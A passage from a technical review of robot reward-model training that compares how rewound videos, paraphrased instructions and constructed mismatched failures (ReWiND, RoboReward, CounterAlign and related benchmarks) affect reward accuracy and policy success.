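| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
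| Without generated instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Without Open-X | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Without the 100 demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Rewinding had its largest effect on the ranking of attempts, which is what Zhang and colleagues meant it to improve. Without it, the ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.56. If no task had more than one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, that fall would mean errors on 15 of the 17 tasks instead of 6. On demonstrations of the training tasks, the correlation was 1.00 with or without rewinding, so that test could not have revealed the ranking errors.

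Removing the generated instructions lowered the correlation under reworded instructions from 0.74 to 0.52, as one would expect. It also lowered the score for ranking attempts to 0.62, almost as much as removing rewinding did, although that test involved no rewording. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this second drop. One likely reason is that the instructions for the 17 tasks were also new to the model, and without the generated instructions it would have seen only one phrase for each training task.

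The last row shows why successful demonstrations make a poor test. With a position code on every frame, the model did better on successful videos and worse on real attempts, probably because it had learned to raise its score regardless of what happened. Video-Language Critic, a rival method that trains a model to score later frames higher, had the same weakness, but more severely. Its correlation was 0.62 on successful demonstrations and −0.18 on the ranking of attempts, where the best rival reached 0.47.

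The ranking score was still 0.76 without Open-X, but fell to 0.18 without the 100 demonstrations. Recognising failure in this setting therefore depended mostly on the small set, while Open-X mainly helped with new motions and wordings. But each row changes only one component, so none shows how much rewinding adds when the 100 demonstrations are the only data. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

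Still, this is more direct evidence than LangGoalIRL's ablation. The attempts came from policies that were independent of the learned reward, and both augmentations improved the reward's scores on those attempts.

### Policies trained on the reward

To teach a new task, Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on the demonstrations, labelled with the learned reward, and then let it practise. At each step of practice it received

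$$\hat{r}_t=R_\theta(o_{1:t},g)+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success at }t],$$

where $b$ is a bonus for completing the task and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. They used eight of the 17 unseen simulated tasks, which they chose because the starting policy behaved reasonably on them. After 100,000 steps the success rate was 79%, compared with about 40% for Video-Language Critic. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results and leave out the best and worst quarters.

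On a pair of cheap real arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Practice with Video-Language Critic's reward raised it from 8% to 10%. The reward model had five demonstrations per training task, but the policy had ten because the policy had become the bottleneck. Two of the five tasks came from the training distribution. The others added clutter, moved a plate further away, or called the object "fruit-colored". For the real robots, Zhang and colleagues tested the reward only on successful videos, so they did not check whether it ranked failed attempts below successful ones. On those videos, which covered five held-out tasks, the reward's correlation with time was 0.91.

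The policy also received a bonus when it succeeded, so the learned reward did not have to detect when the task was complete. On the real arms, a person who was already there to reset the scene judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In simulation the bonus was 200, whereas the learned reward could add only about 1 per step for at most 128 steps. The learned reward still made a difference, since policies that got only the bonus almost never succeeded.

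Zhang and colleagues considered replacing the person with a threshold on the learned score, but the range of scores varied too much between new tasks. A reward that ranks attempts correctly within a task may still not indicate when the task is done.

Even with a good reward, ReWiND did not help a policy that started out confidently performing the wrong task in the real-world experiments. This was partly because the training method kept the policy close to its original behaviour.

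### Does a dropped cup look like a reversed grasp?

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that real setbacks, such as dropping a cup, unfold forwards in time. When a video of a lift is played backwards, the gripper lowers the cup upright and releases it once it is on the table. The rewound video doesn't show what happens when a cup slips, which is that it falls almost at once, may land on its side, and leaves the gripper empty in mid-air.

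Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that random rewinding can produce physically implausible sequences. They argue that such sequences will not occur when the model is in use, so its scores for them should not affect the policy. This addresses the worry that implausible sequences do harm, but leaves open whether the model will recognise failures that no rewound clip resembles.

Rewinding may still do harm, because what a network learns from one clip can change its score for another. This could happen with repetitive tasks such as scrubbing a plate, which looks much the same in both directions, so a rewound clip may pair ordinary scrubbing with falling progress targets. ReWiND did score a successful scrubbing demonstration poorly, though Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a hidden sponge, poor camera angles and the lack of two-armed robots in the Open-X dataset.

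Tests on real robots suggest that rewound clips still help with genuine failures. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for folding T-shirts and unloading dishes, then used them to sort 36 robot attempts at each task into successes, partial successes and failures. The table shows how many attempts the models sorted correctly.

| Task and model | Successes (of 12) | Partial successes (of 12) | Failures (of 12) | Total (of 36) |
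|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, SARM | 12 | 11 | 12 | 35 |
| T-shirt, SARM without rewinding | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| T-shirt, ReWiND | 12 | 8 | 7 | 27 |
| Dishes, SARM | 10 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| Dishes, SARM without rewinding | 12 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| Dishes, ReWiND | 12 | 9 | 7 | 28 |

Without rewinding, SARM was too optimistic and missed more failures. On the dishes, however, rewinding made it stop classifying two real successes as successes. Error on held-out human demonstrations was almost the same with and without rewinding, so again the difference appeared only on the robot's own attempts.

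### Later uses and replacements

SARM keeps rewinding and the first-frame position code but changes the progress labels. In the T-shirt videos, elapsed time can give the same fully flattened shirt a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. Annotators therefore mark where each stage begins and ends. A frame in stage $k$ gets the label

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar{\alpha}_k\,\tau_t,$$

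where $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the average share of a demonstration that stage $k$ takes up, $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the earlier stages, and $\tau_t$ is the fraction of the current stage that has elapsed. If reaching for a drawer takes 60% of the time on average, the moment when the hand arrives always gets 0.6. This fixes an error that rewinding preserves, because a reversed frame simply inherits its original label. But it takes more human work, and Chen and colleagues used 700 annotated demonstrations for the T-shirts alone.

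*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ReWiND, applies rewinding to a much larger model. Robometer is a vision-language model fine-tuned on data that include over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, with many real failures. It learns to prefer a forward clip to a rewound clip from the same video, and also learns progress labels.

Liang and colleagues removed one kind of training pair at a time and tested each resulting model on attempts from new scenes. They measured ranking with Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

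| Training pairs | Ranking of attempts | Score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Without rewound clips | 0.480 | 0.150 |
| Without pairs of better and worse real attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Without pairs from different tasks | 0.560 | 0.260 |

Removing the rewound clips hurt the model most, even though it still had real failures to learn from. A rewound clip differs from the original only in the order of events. A real failure may also differ in lighting, layout or camera angle, which could explain why the model learned something extra from the rewound clips.

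Rewinding does not compensate for a weak network. A version of ReWiND's small transformer, trained on the same million trajectories, ranked attempts in the new scenes no better than chance, with a correlation of 0.01. ReWiND's success in Meta-World had depended on demonstrations from that setting.

Small mistakes are harder to detect than a fully reversed action. For *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations in which the operator fumbled and tried again. Annotators marked when each correction began, and the ReTVL model learned to score frames around that moment lower than frames shortly before and after. On four real tasks, Robometer scored the frames before the mistake above those around the retry 8.6% of the time, compared with 74.0% for ReTVL. Yet on clean demonstrations, Robometer's scores correlated almost perfectly with time (0.994).

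ReTVL learned from 30 annotated trajectories per task, which may account for part of its lead. Another progress model, which Qin and colleagues implemented without retry labels, got 29.6%. A slightly crooked grasp looks almost like a good one, and a rewound demonstration won't contain it unless the expert made that mistake.

Other methods alter videos in more ways or generate failures. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, World Value Models reverses frames and also repeats them to add pauses to the training data. DenseReward creates failures in a simulator, while RoboReward cuts successful videos short and changes their instructions. *The Right Kind of Wrong* argues for collecting more realistic failures, since altered successes do not cover the plausible mistakes robots make. Its experiments added failures from real robots, human videos or simulation to the training of Robometer,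 which had already trained on rewound clips. Average policy success across three real tasks rose from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source of the failures.

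## Rewording the instruction: paraphrase training and paraphrase tests

Unlike rewinding, which changes the video, paraphrasing changes only the instruction, on the assumption that the true score stays the same. A language model can write ten versions of "open the drawer" in seconds, but making sure they all mean the same thing is harder.

### Writing and filtering paraphrases

Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, trained a robot policy, GRIF, on about 7,000 trajectories with instructions and 47,000 without. They prompted GPT-3.5 to write five variations of each instruction, concisely and with synonyms, and picked among them at random during training. The table shows GPT-3.5's variations of "put the mushroom in the metal pot".

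| GPT-3.5's version | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Place the fungus in the metallic container" | Both objects have broader names |
| "Insert the mushroom into the steel vessel" | The metal is now steel, and "vessel" is broader than "pot" |
| "Set the toadstool inside the iron cauldron" | A different mushroom, a specific metal and a different container |
| "Position the champignon within the tin pot" | A specific mushroom and a specific metal |
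| "Place the fungi in the metallic kettle" | A different container |

If the scene has one mushroom and one metal pot, all five versions still lead to the right objects. On a counter with both a pot and a kettle, the last version describes a different task, so pairing it with the original demonstration creates a false positive. Myers and colleagues say that paraphrases "slightly improved" generalisation to new language in early experiments. They then used paraphrases for every model they compared, so their main results don't show how much the paraphrases helped.

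A reward model that learns from both successes and failures needs paraphrases that are fulfilled in exactly the same situations as the original instruction. A policy that only copies successes can also use broader paraphrases, because any video of a mushroom going into a metal pot also shows a fungus going into a metallic container. For a reward model, broader paraphrases can make failure labels wrong. A robot that puts the mushroom in a metal bowl has failed the original instruction but fulfilled the broader one, so the video should not be labelled a failure under the broader wording. Narrower paraphrases can make success labels wrong, because a video that fulfils the original instruction may not fulfil a narrower one.

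Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tried to enforce this for 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark:

1. A language model writes ten candidates per task in each of five styles, such as swapping synonyms, restructuring the sentence or adding typing errors. The prompt tells it to keep every object, material and location, and to leave vague instructions vague.
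2. A second language model rejects any candidate that could require a robot to do something different.
3. A program compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and drops candidates that are too far from the original.
4. From the remaining candidates, the program picks seven per style that differ as much as possible from each other.

The filters rejected 118 of the 2,000 candidates, and the second model accounted for 115 of those. It caught a paraphrase that changed placing an object to dropping it, which the embeddings rated as very similar (0.93 out of 1). But one of the researchers read 240 paraphrases that had passed and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task. The true error rate is uncertain because this was one person's judgment, with no reasons recorded.

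During training, a program replaces the instruction with a random paraphrase, either every time or with a fixed probability. Li and colleagues tried both on one set of LIBERO tasks. Policies succeeded on 84% of paraphrased instructions when training always used paraphrases and on 78% when it used them half the time. In both cases, they succeeded about 82% of the time with the original wording.

### Robot reward models change their scores

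Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested whether reward models give the same trajectory the same score when only the instruction's wording changes. Their benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 real-robot trajectories with ground-truth progress labels and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per trajectory. The paraphrases change individual words, the sentence structure, or the way the instruction expresses the action and the goal. The last kind of change might turn "open the drawer" into "the drawer should be open". Those two instructions differ if the drawer starts open, so such rewrites need checking against the video as well as the original sentence.

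Jeung and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could substantially change a VLM's progress score, and sometimes changed the score from failure to success. Both proprietary and open models were unstable in this way, and more so as the rewrites moved further from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned explicitly were not reliably more stable. Dedicated reward models, which had been trained on scored robot trajectories, were much more stable.

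That difference suggests that training on trajectories helps, but it does not show how much paraphrases contribute, because dedicated reward models differ from general VLMs in many other ways. The most direct evidence that paraphrase training helps a robot reward model is still ReWiND's ablation, where removing the generated instructions made the scores less reliable under new wordings.

The harm from an unstable score depends on how the score is used. If a rewording lowers every attempt's score by 0.2, the ranking of the attempts stays the same, and so does a policy update that only compares attempts under one instruction. But a filter that keeps attempts scoring above 0.5 would discard some good ones. If the rewording lowers some scores more than others, the ranking can change too.

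The cause may be more basic than how the models handle language. *GridWM-Judge* (2026) describes similar instability in VLMs that judge agents in simple grid worlds. Their verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and the way the images were drawn. The paper suggests that the models may not reliably track how actions change the scene. Paraphrase training could make such a model's verdicts consistent without making them correct.

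### Consistency training for language reward models

Reward models for text have the same weakness, and in their case researchers have tested a remedy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered examples from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. The 28 kinds of alteration included paraphrases, typing errors, added quotation marks and reformatted answers. A change such as extra quotation marks might justify a lower score, but it affects both responses equally, so the better one should still score higher. They therefore measured how often the reward model ranked the pair correctly before and after the change.

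All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested became less accurate. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell from above 95% to 73% when the researchers swapped the answer formats of the correct and incorrect solutions. In the original benchmark, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading, so a model could score well by recognising the format.

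To make a reward model more stable, they had a language model paraphrase each training response $y$ as $\tilde{y}$ and compared two training losses. In both, $x$ is the prompt and $s$ is the human score. The first simply adds the paraphrase as another example with the same label:

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\big(R(x,\tilde{y})-s\big)^2.$$

The second penalises any difference between the two scores:

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

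with $\alpha=10$ in the main experiments. Suppose the correct score is 0.8. A model that gives 0.8 to the original and 0.6 to the paraphrase has a loss of 0.04 under the first formula and 0.4 under the second. A model that gives 0.6 to both has losses of 0.08 and 0.04. The first formula prefers the model that is right once, while the second prefers the one that is consistently a little wrong.

The table gives ranking accuracy on the original benchmark, followed by accuracy averaged over the altered versions.

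| Subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On difficult chat, the consistency penalty roughly halved the accuracy drop from original to altered examples, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original examples. On safety, the drop also shrank, but accuracy on the altered examples fell too, so the reward did not improve. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting partly inflates the original accuracies, which would make the lost points less important. They attribute the safety result to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

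The improvements also did not closely match what the model was trained on. On difficult chat, the penalty barely changed the drop caused by paraphrases alone (6.4 points, against 6.6 with standard training), but it reduced the average drop from the other alterations from 17.1 points to 8.9. On ordinary chat, it reduced both. The penalty seems to have made the model less sensitive to surface changes in general.

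Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. A language model judged the responses chosen with the consistency penalty better than those chosen with standard training in up to 59% of cases, depending on the test. The same language model had written the training paraphrases, so it could have favoured responses in its own style.

These results don't transfer directly to robot instructions. A robot reward model must handle reworded prompts, but Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses, which correspond to the robot's video. They left the prompts unchanged because paraphrasing them had worked less well in early trials.

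### Paraphrase training for robot policies

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues reworded the instruction, but they trained policies rather than reward models. They used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy. Each of its released versions had been trained on ten LIBERO instructions, one fixed sentence per task. LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks share a single scene, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction.

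They trained the LIBERO-Goal version for another 2,000 steps on its original demonstrations, replacing every instruction with a paraphrase. They also trained a control policy on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, but kept the original instructions. Each success rate below comes from 250 episodes.

| Policy | Original wording | Paraphrase | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
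| Before further training | 76.0% | 39.2% | −36.8 |
| Trained further with paraphrases | 78.4% | 74.4% | −4.0 |
| Trained further with original wording | 78.0% | 34.4% | −43.6 |

The improvement from −36.8 to −4.0 must have come from the paraphrases rather than the extra training, because the control had the same extra training and still lost 43.6 points.

A control also prevents the opposite mistake of blaming paraphrases for a loss they didn't cause. After paraphrase training, OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger variant, fell from 100% to 96.8% on the original LIBERO-Goal wording. Its control fell to 97.2%, so the further training itself probably caused most of the loss.

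The paraphrases in the table's test had also appeared in training. On LIBERO-Spatial, another set of ten tasks, Li and colleagues tested more conversational phrasings held out of training. The policy trained on paraphrases succeeded 83.6% of the time and the control 56.4%, so the benefit extended to new wordings, although a language model had written those too. Adding a penalty for inconsistent actions did not measurably improve results further, unlike the consistency penalty in reWordBench.

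The filters may have made the test easier by keeping object names fixed. LIBERO-Para, a benchmark with 4,092 paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions, also renames objects, so "the middle drawer of the cabinet" can become "the middle compartment of the cupboard". OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33 points on it, compared with 10.4 on Li and colleagues' paraphrases. The rewordings hardest for a model are also the most likely to change the task, as with the toadstool and the kettle.

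Paraphrase training was less effective on this harder test. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) generated about 27,000 paraphrases, removed those that exactly matched a test instruction, and fine-tuned a small policy, SmolVLA, on the rest. The fine-tuned policy scored 36.5% on a sample of LIBERO-Para episodes, compared with about 8% on the benchmark for SmolVLA without this training. The paper's own system trains a separate text encoder on the same paraphrases and never passes the words to the part that controls the arm. It scored 78.5% on the same episodes, so how a model uses paraphrases can matter as much as having them.

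These results are for policies, not reward models. A policy that misreads an instruction at one step may reach a state it cannot recover from, whereas a reward model only has to judge the video it receives. The 40-point gap between the two trained policies shows that a network can learn to recognise a task from varied wording, but it does not predict how much more accurate a reward model would become.

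### Invariance to wording and sensitivity to meaning

A reward model that ignores the instruction gives every paraphrase the same score, so it passes any test of consistency. Wu and colleagues distinguish robustness to changes that preserve meaning from sensitivity to changes that alter it. For a trajectory $\tau$ that fulfils instruction $g$, one can measure both:

$$\text{wording gap}=\left|R(\tau,g)-R(\tau,g')\right|,\qquad \text{meaning gap}=R(\tau,g)-R(\tau,g^-),$$

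where $g'$ is a paraphrase and $g^-$ is an instruction that the trajectory does not fulfil. A good reward has a small wording gap and a large meaning gap. The table shows three possible reward models judging a video in which the arm opens the drawer.

| Reward model | "Open the drawer" | "Pull the drawer open" | "Close the drawer" | Wording gap | Meaning gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
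| Recognises only the training sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judges the task correctly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Either gap alone would give one of the two bad models a perfect result.

Li and colleagues found a real case of the first kind among policies. On LIBERO-Object, where each task is to put a particular grocery item in a basket, paraphrasing the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 1.6 points, so it looked robust to wording. But when the instruction named a different item, the policy still fetched the original one 96.4% of the time, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not identify the task, its success under another task's instruction was zero.

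The original OpenVLA was closer to the second kind. Its performance tended to drop more when a paraphrase was less similar to the training sentence, but the size of the drop did not correlate with the researcher's judgement of whether the paraphrase kept the meaning.

A reward model trained on paraphrased instructions using only successful videos can learn to ignore the instruction, because every wording has the same label. Penalising the model for scoring paraphrases differently doesn't prevent this, because a model that ignores the instruction gives them all the same score.

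Li and colleagues checked for this in their policies, and success under the wrong instruction stayed at zero on LIBERO-Goal after paraphrase training. But a whole different task is a large change, and a policy could pass that check while missing smaller ones. On LIBERO-Spatial, the paraphrases that the researcher had judged to change the task lowered the control's score by 40.2 points, but lowered the score of the policy trained on paraphrases by only 1.9. Li and colleagues do not establish whether that policy learned to overlook real differences between instructions or the researcher judged the paraphrases too strictly.

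The survey by Liang and colleagues explains why more paraphrased instructions for successful videos would not be enough for a reward model. A model that judges success can reject a wrong object or destination only if its training included such failures, or if its judgment depends on the instruction. Pairing a video with a counterfactual instruction, which the video does not fulfil, provides the low-scoring examples that paraphrases lack.

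## Pairing a successful video with the wrong instruction: RoboReward and CounterAlign (2026)

A video of an arm opening a drawer shows a failure if the instruction was to close it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used this fact to build a large set of failures from robot demonstrations. Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, the public collection that ReWiND also drew on. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each of its component datasets and gave each the top score of 5. They then made lower-scoring examples by writing new instructions for complete videos and by cutting videos short while keeping their instructions.

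Lee and colleagues also included natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and score each attempt's progress from 0 to 100. They converted these scores to the same 1-to-5 scale.

### Writing instructions that a video does not fulfil

RoboReward gives one score to a whole attempt, based on how things stand at the end.

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
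| 1 | No relevant change, for example because the robot handled the wrong object |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

In one of the paper's examples, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. The pipeline turns such a success into lower-scoring examples as follows:

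1. GPT-5 mini, a VLM, receives one frame per second and the original instruction. It describes the objects, their positions, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. From this description, GPT-5 mini plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one instruction per score. For the pepper video these might include "clean the pot on the stove", which earns a 1, and "place pepper in the shelf", which earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper.
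4. GPT-5 mini checks that the set is consistent. If it isn't, the pipeline generates a new set.
5. GPT-5 mini compares each instruction and its score with the video, and the pipeline discards any pair that it rejects.

The prompts try to rule out instructions that the robot fulfilled by accident. The new instruction can't be an easier part of the original. "Pick up the pepper" would break this rule, since the robot did pick it up and would deserve a 5 for that instruction. The new instruction also can't describe something already true at the start, because a robot that did nothing would then succeed.

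For near misses, the prompts distinguish minor requirements from major ones. If the right object is in the right place, a small orientation error lowers the score by one point. A video of the pepper lying on its side in the pot could therefore score 4 for the instruction "Stand the pepper upright in the pot".

After this step the same video appears with several different scores, so a model that ignores the instruction can't fit them all. ReWiND's mismatched pairs have a similar purpose, but their videos usually show objects other than those in the instruction. Here the pot, the stove and the pepper are all in view, and the model has to identify what the robot did with them.

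The final check may also discard useful examples. Its prompt lists handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, but also requires rejecting cases where the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. Applied strictly, that rule would remove many of the wrong-object failures that the earlier steps produced. This could be one reason the two RoboReward models gave scores of 4 and 5 to a robot that moved an egg instead of an onion, in a case from *TrustRoboReward* (2026).

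### Cutting videos short

A program creates the other kind of failure by cutting a successful video short at an early, middle or late point and keeping the instruction unchanged. The pepper video might stop with the gripper above the pepper, or later with the pepper in the air. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

Lee and colleagues object that ReWiND's rewinding disregards the content of the demonstration. In their own pipeline, a model at least examines where each clip ends before the score enters the training set. But the clips also end artificially, often in the middle of a movement. Clips cut from a successful video can't show a natural failure such as the arm finishing its whole routine and coming to rest beside a drawer that is still shut.

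Clipping also makes a reward model less able to rely on writing style to predict scores, a benefit the paper does not discuss. Without clipping, every original instruction in the Open X-Embodiment data has a score of 5 and every new one has a score of 4 or less, so a model could lower its error by recognising Qwen3's style, as LangGoalIRL's discriminator could with generated text. The clips pair original instructions with low scores, but this does not remove the shortcut, because no generated instruction has a 5. In the planning prompt, Lee and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to match the style of the original instruction, but they report no test of whether a model could guess the scores from the text alone.

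### What the constructed failures improved

The finished training set has 45,072 video-instruction pairs, of which 7,337 come from RoboArena. Lee and colleagues used it to fine-tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. They built their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 other examples and made sure no original task description appeared in both sets.

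They then trained the 4B model again without the clipped videos, and once more without any constructed failures. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 1-to-5 scale, so predicting 4 for a perfect attempt is an error of 1. The last row shows the same model before any of this training.

| Training data for the 4B model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
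| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any constructed failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (original Qwen3-VL) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Adding constructed failures to the training set cut the error on the whole benchmark from 1.450 to 0.845. Training without them was worse than no training. This makes sense because every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a score of 5, and only the RoboArena videos had any other score. A model could learn to give a 5 to any video that looked like it came from Open X-Embodiment. On a test set with equal numbers of each score, a model that always gave a 5 would have an error of 2.

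On RoboArena, constructed failures made no real difference. The gap between 0.806 and 0.797 amounts to nine points of score spread over 1,000 attempts, and it favours the model trained without them. Training did help on these attempts, since the original model's error was 0.929, but the RoboArena data and the unaltered demonstrations were enough to produce that gain. (In a later test by *Robo2Process* (2026), the released 4B model had a higher RoboArena error, 1.089.)

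The two columns give different results because they contain different kinds of failure. Apart from RoboArena, the benchmark comes from Open X-Embodiment, where the same pipeline made the low-scoring examples and the training data. These examples also dominate the overall figure because Lee and colleagues average the errors of 23 subsets. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the videos but counts for only one twenty-third of the result.

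One annotator checked each test example by watching the video, reading GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score and either accepting or rejecting it. Lee and colleagues dropped the rejected examples. This check doesn't make the failures any more natural, but it does make the labels more trustworthy, although seeing the explanation first may have swayed some annotators.

GPT-5 mini's result is another reason to treat the benchmark with care. It came second of 22 models overall, with an error of 0.691, behind the 8B RoboReward model at 0.665. Its error was far lower than the original 8B Qwen3-VL's on the Open X-Embodiment subsets (0.683 against 0.894) but slightly higher on RoboArena (0.862 against 0.847). GPT-5 mini had planned the constructed failures and approved their scores, so it probably agrees with those labels more often than an equally capable model would.

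The ablation therefore shows that training on constructed failures makes a model much better at scoring constructed failures, on tasks and instructions it has not seen. This still improves the reward, because it reduces errors where the model doesn't follow the instruction, such as giving "clean the pot" a 5 because a pepper went into the pot. The ablation provides no evidence that the extra data improves the scoring of a slipped grip or a dropped cup.

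The RoboArena result doesn't show that constructed failures are useless for natural ones either. Both versions of the model were trained on thousands of natural attempts from RoboArena, which may have left little for the constructed ones to add. Someone with five drawer videos has no such attempts. Lee and colleagues didn't run the experiment closest to that situation, which would be to train on the demonstrations and constructed failures alone and test on RoboArena.

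### Reward accuracy and policy success

Lee and colleagues also asked whether a more accurate reward trains a better policy. They used three simulated tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark for robot arms, and fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict the simulator's progress labels. They saved the model at several stages of training, measured each version's error on held-out attempts, and trained a policy with each version as the reward. Reward accuracy and final policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

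This supports using accuracy as a test, but it isn't evidence for the augmentation, because the models learned from simulator labels, with no constructed failures. The comparison also ranges from an untrained model to a fully trained one, and it would be surprising if such large differences in accuracy had no effect. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence on whether small differences on a benchmark matter.

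The same experiments influenced the choice of a five-point score. Policies trained on a learned progress reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true success signal, whether the progress scores were continuous or in five steps. Policies trained on a learned reward that only distinguished success from failure did much worse.

The real-robot test used the 8B model as the reward on two tasks it hadn't been trained on. A robot arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded and practised for 6,000 steps. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

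| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

With the learned reward, the robot came within two successes in 20 of its result with the human reward on the drawer task, and fell five short on the monkey task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data, was a much weaker reward. In one drawer attempt, the gripper missed the handle and fell to the side, but the model's score was 5. Its description of the video also incorrectly had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Another attempt, in which the drawer did open, received a 2.

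A reward with this error would have failed on the slipped grip in the drawer example, so RoboReward's success on the drawer task is encouraging. But the robot never practised with a version of RoboReward trained without constructed failures, or with the original Qwen3-VL. The 70-point improvement comes from the whole training set and model together, and much of it could be due to the natural failures from RoboArena.

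### When the wrong instruction is partly right

Constructed failures are useful only if they really are failures. For example, if a drawer starts shut, an expert spends the first few seconds doing the same thing whether the instruction is "open the drawer" or "put the cup in the drawer". If a program pairs those seconds of an "open the drawer" video with the cup instruction and labels them as wrong, it teaches the reward model to penalise correct behaviour.

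RoboReward deals with this by giving partial scores and having GPT-5 mini check them. Lee and colleagues describe the process as too slow and complicated to run while a policy is learning, and use it once to build a dataset. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) makes its mismatched pairs without a large model. It takes every part of the pairs from the demonstrations and handles doubtful pairs in the loss function.

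Their reward model scores a few steps at a time. It receives the current observation, an instruction and a short sequence of actions, and estimates whether these belong together. They make three kinds of altered example for it:

- **New instruction.** The observation and actions stay, and the instruction comes from another demonstration.
- **New actions.** The observation and instruction stay, and the actions come from another demonstration.
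- **Both new.** Only the observation stays. The instruction and the actions come from the same other task.

Changing only the instruction gives a negative example, but a program first checks how much the two tasks resemble each other at that moment. For an observation $o$ with actions $a$, the similarity of another instruction $g'$ is

$$S(g')=\max_{(o',a')}\,S_o(o,o')\,S_a(a,a'),$$

where the maximum runs over every moment in the demonstrations of $g'$. $S_o$ compares image features and $S_a$ compares actions. During the reach for the handle, some moment in the cup demonstrations will have almost the same image and movement, so $S$ will be close to 1. The program leaves such pairs out of the negatives. It also leaves out instructions with a very low similarity, because they would be too easy to reject. Pairs with new actions go through a similar filter.

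This filter works moment by moment. "Put the cup in the drawer" may be too similar to use as a negative during the reach, but a fair negative ten seconds later, when one expert is backing away and the other is carrying a cup. The similarity measures are rules of thumb, though. Two movements can look alike and still carry out different instructions, and a pair in the middle range of similarity can still be a correct match.

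Changing both parts produces examples that are harder to label. Suppose the observation shows an arm in front of a cabinet. The program pairs it with the instruction "open the bottom drawer" from another demonstration, and with the actions the expert took there from a similar arm position. The actions are right if the cabinet stands in the same place in both scenes, but if it has moved, the gripper will miss the handle. Kondoh and colleagues treat these examples as unlabelled and use a loss designed for unlabelled data.

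### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from known successes and a mixture of unknown examples. Let $D$ be the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ be the proportion of successes in the mixture. Three averages are needed:

- $L_E^{+}$ is the average of $-\log D$ over expert examples, the usual penalty for scoring them too low.
- $L_E^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over the same examples, the penalty they would incur if they were failures.
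- $L_U^{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over the unlabelled examples.

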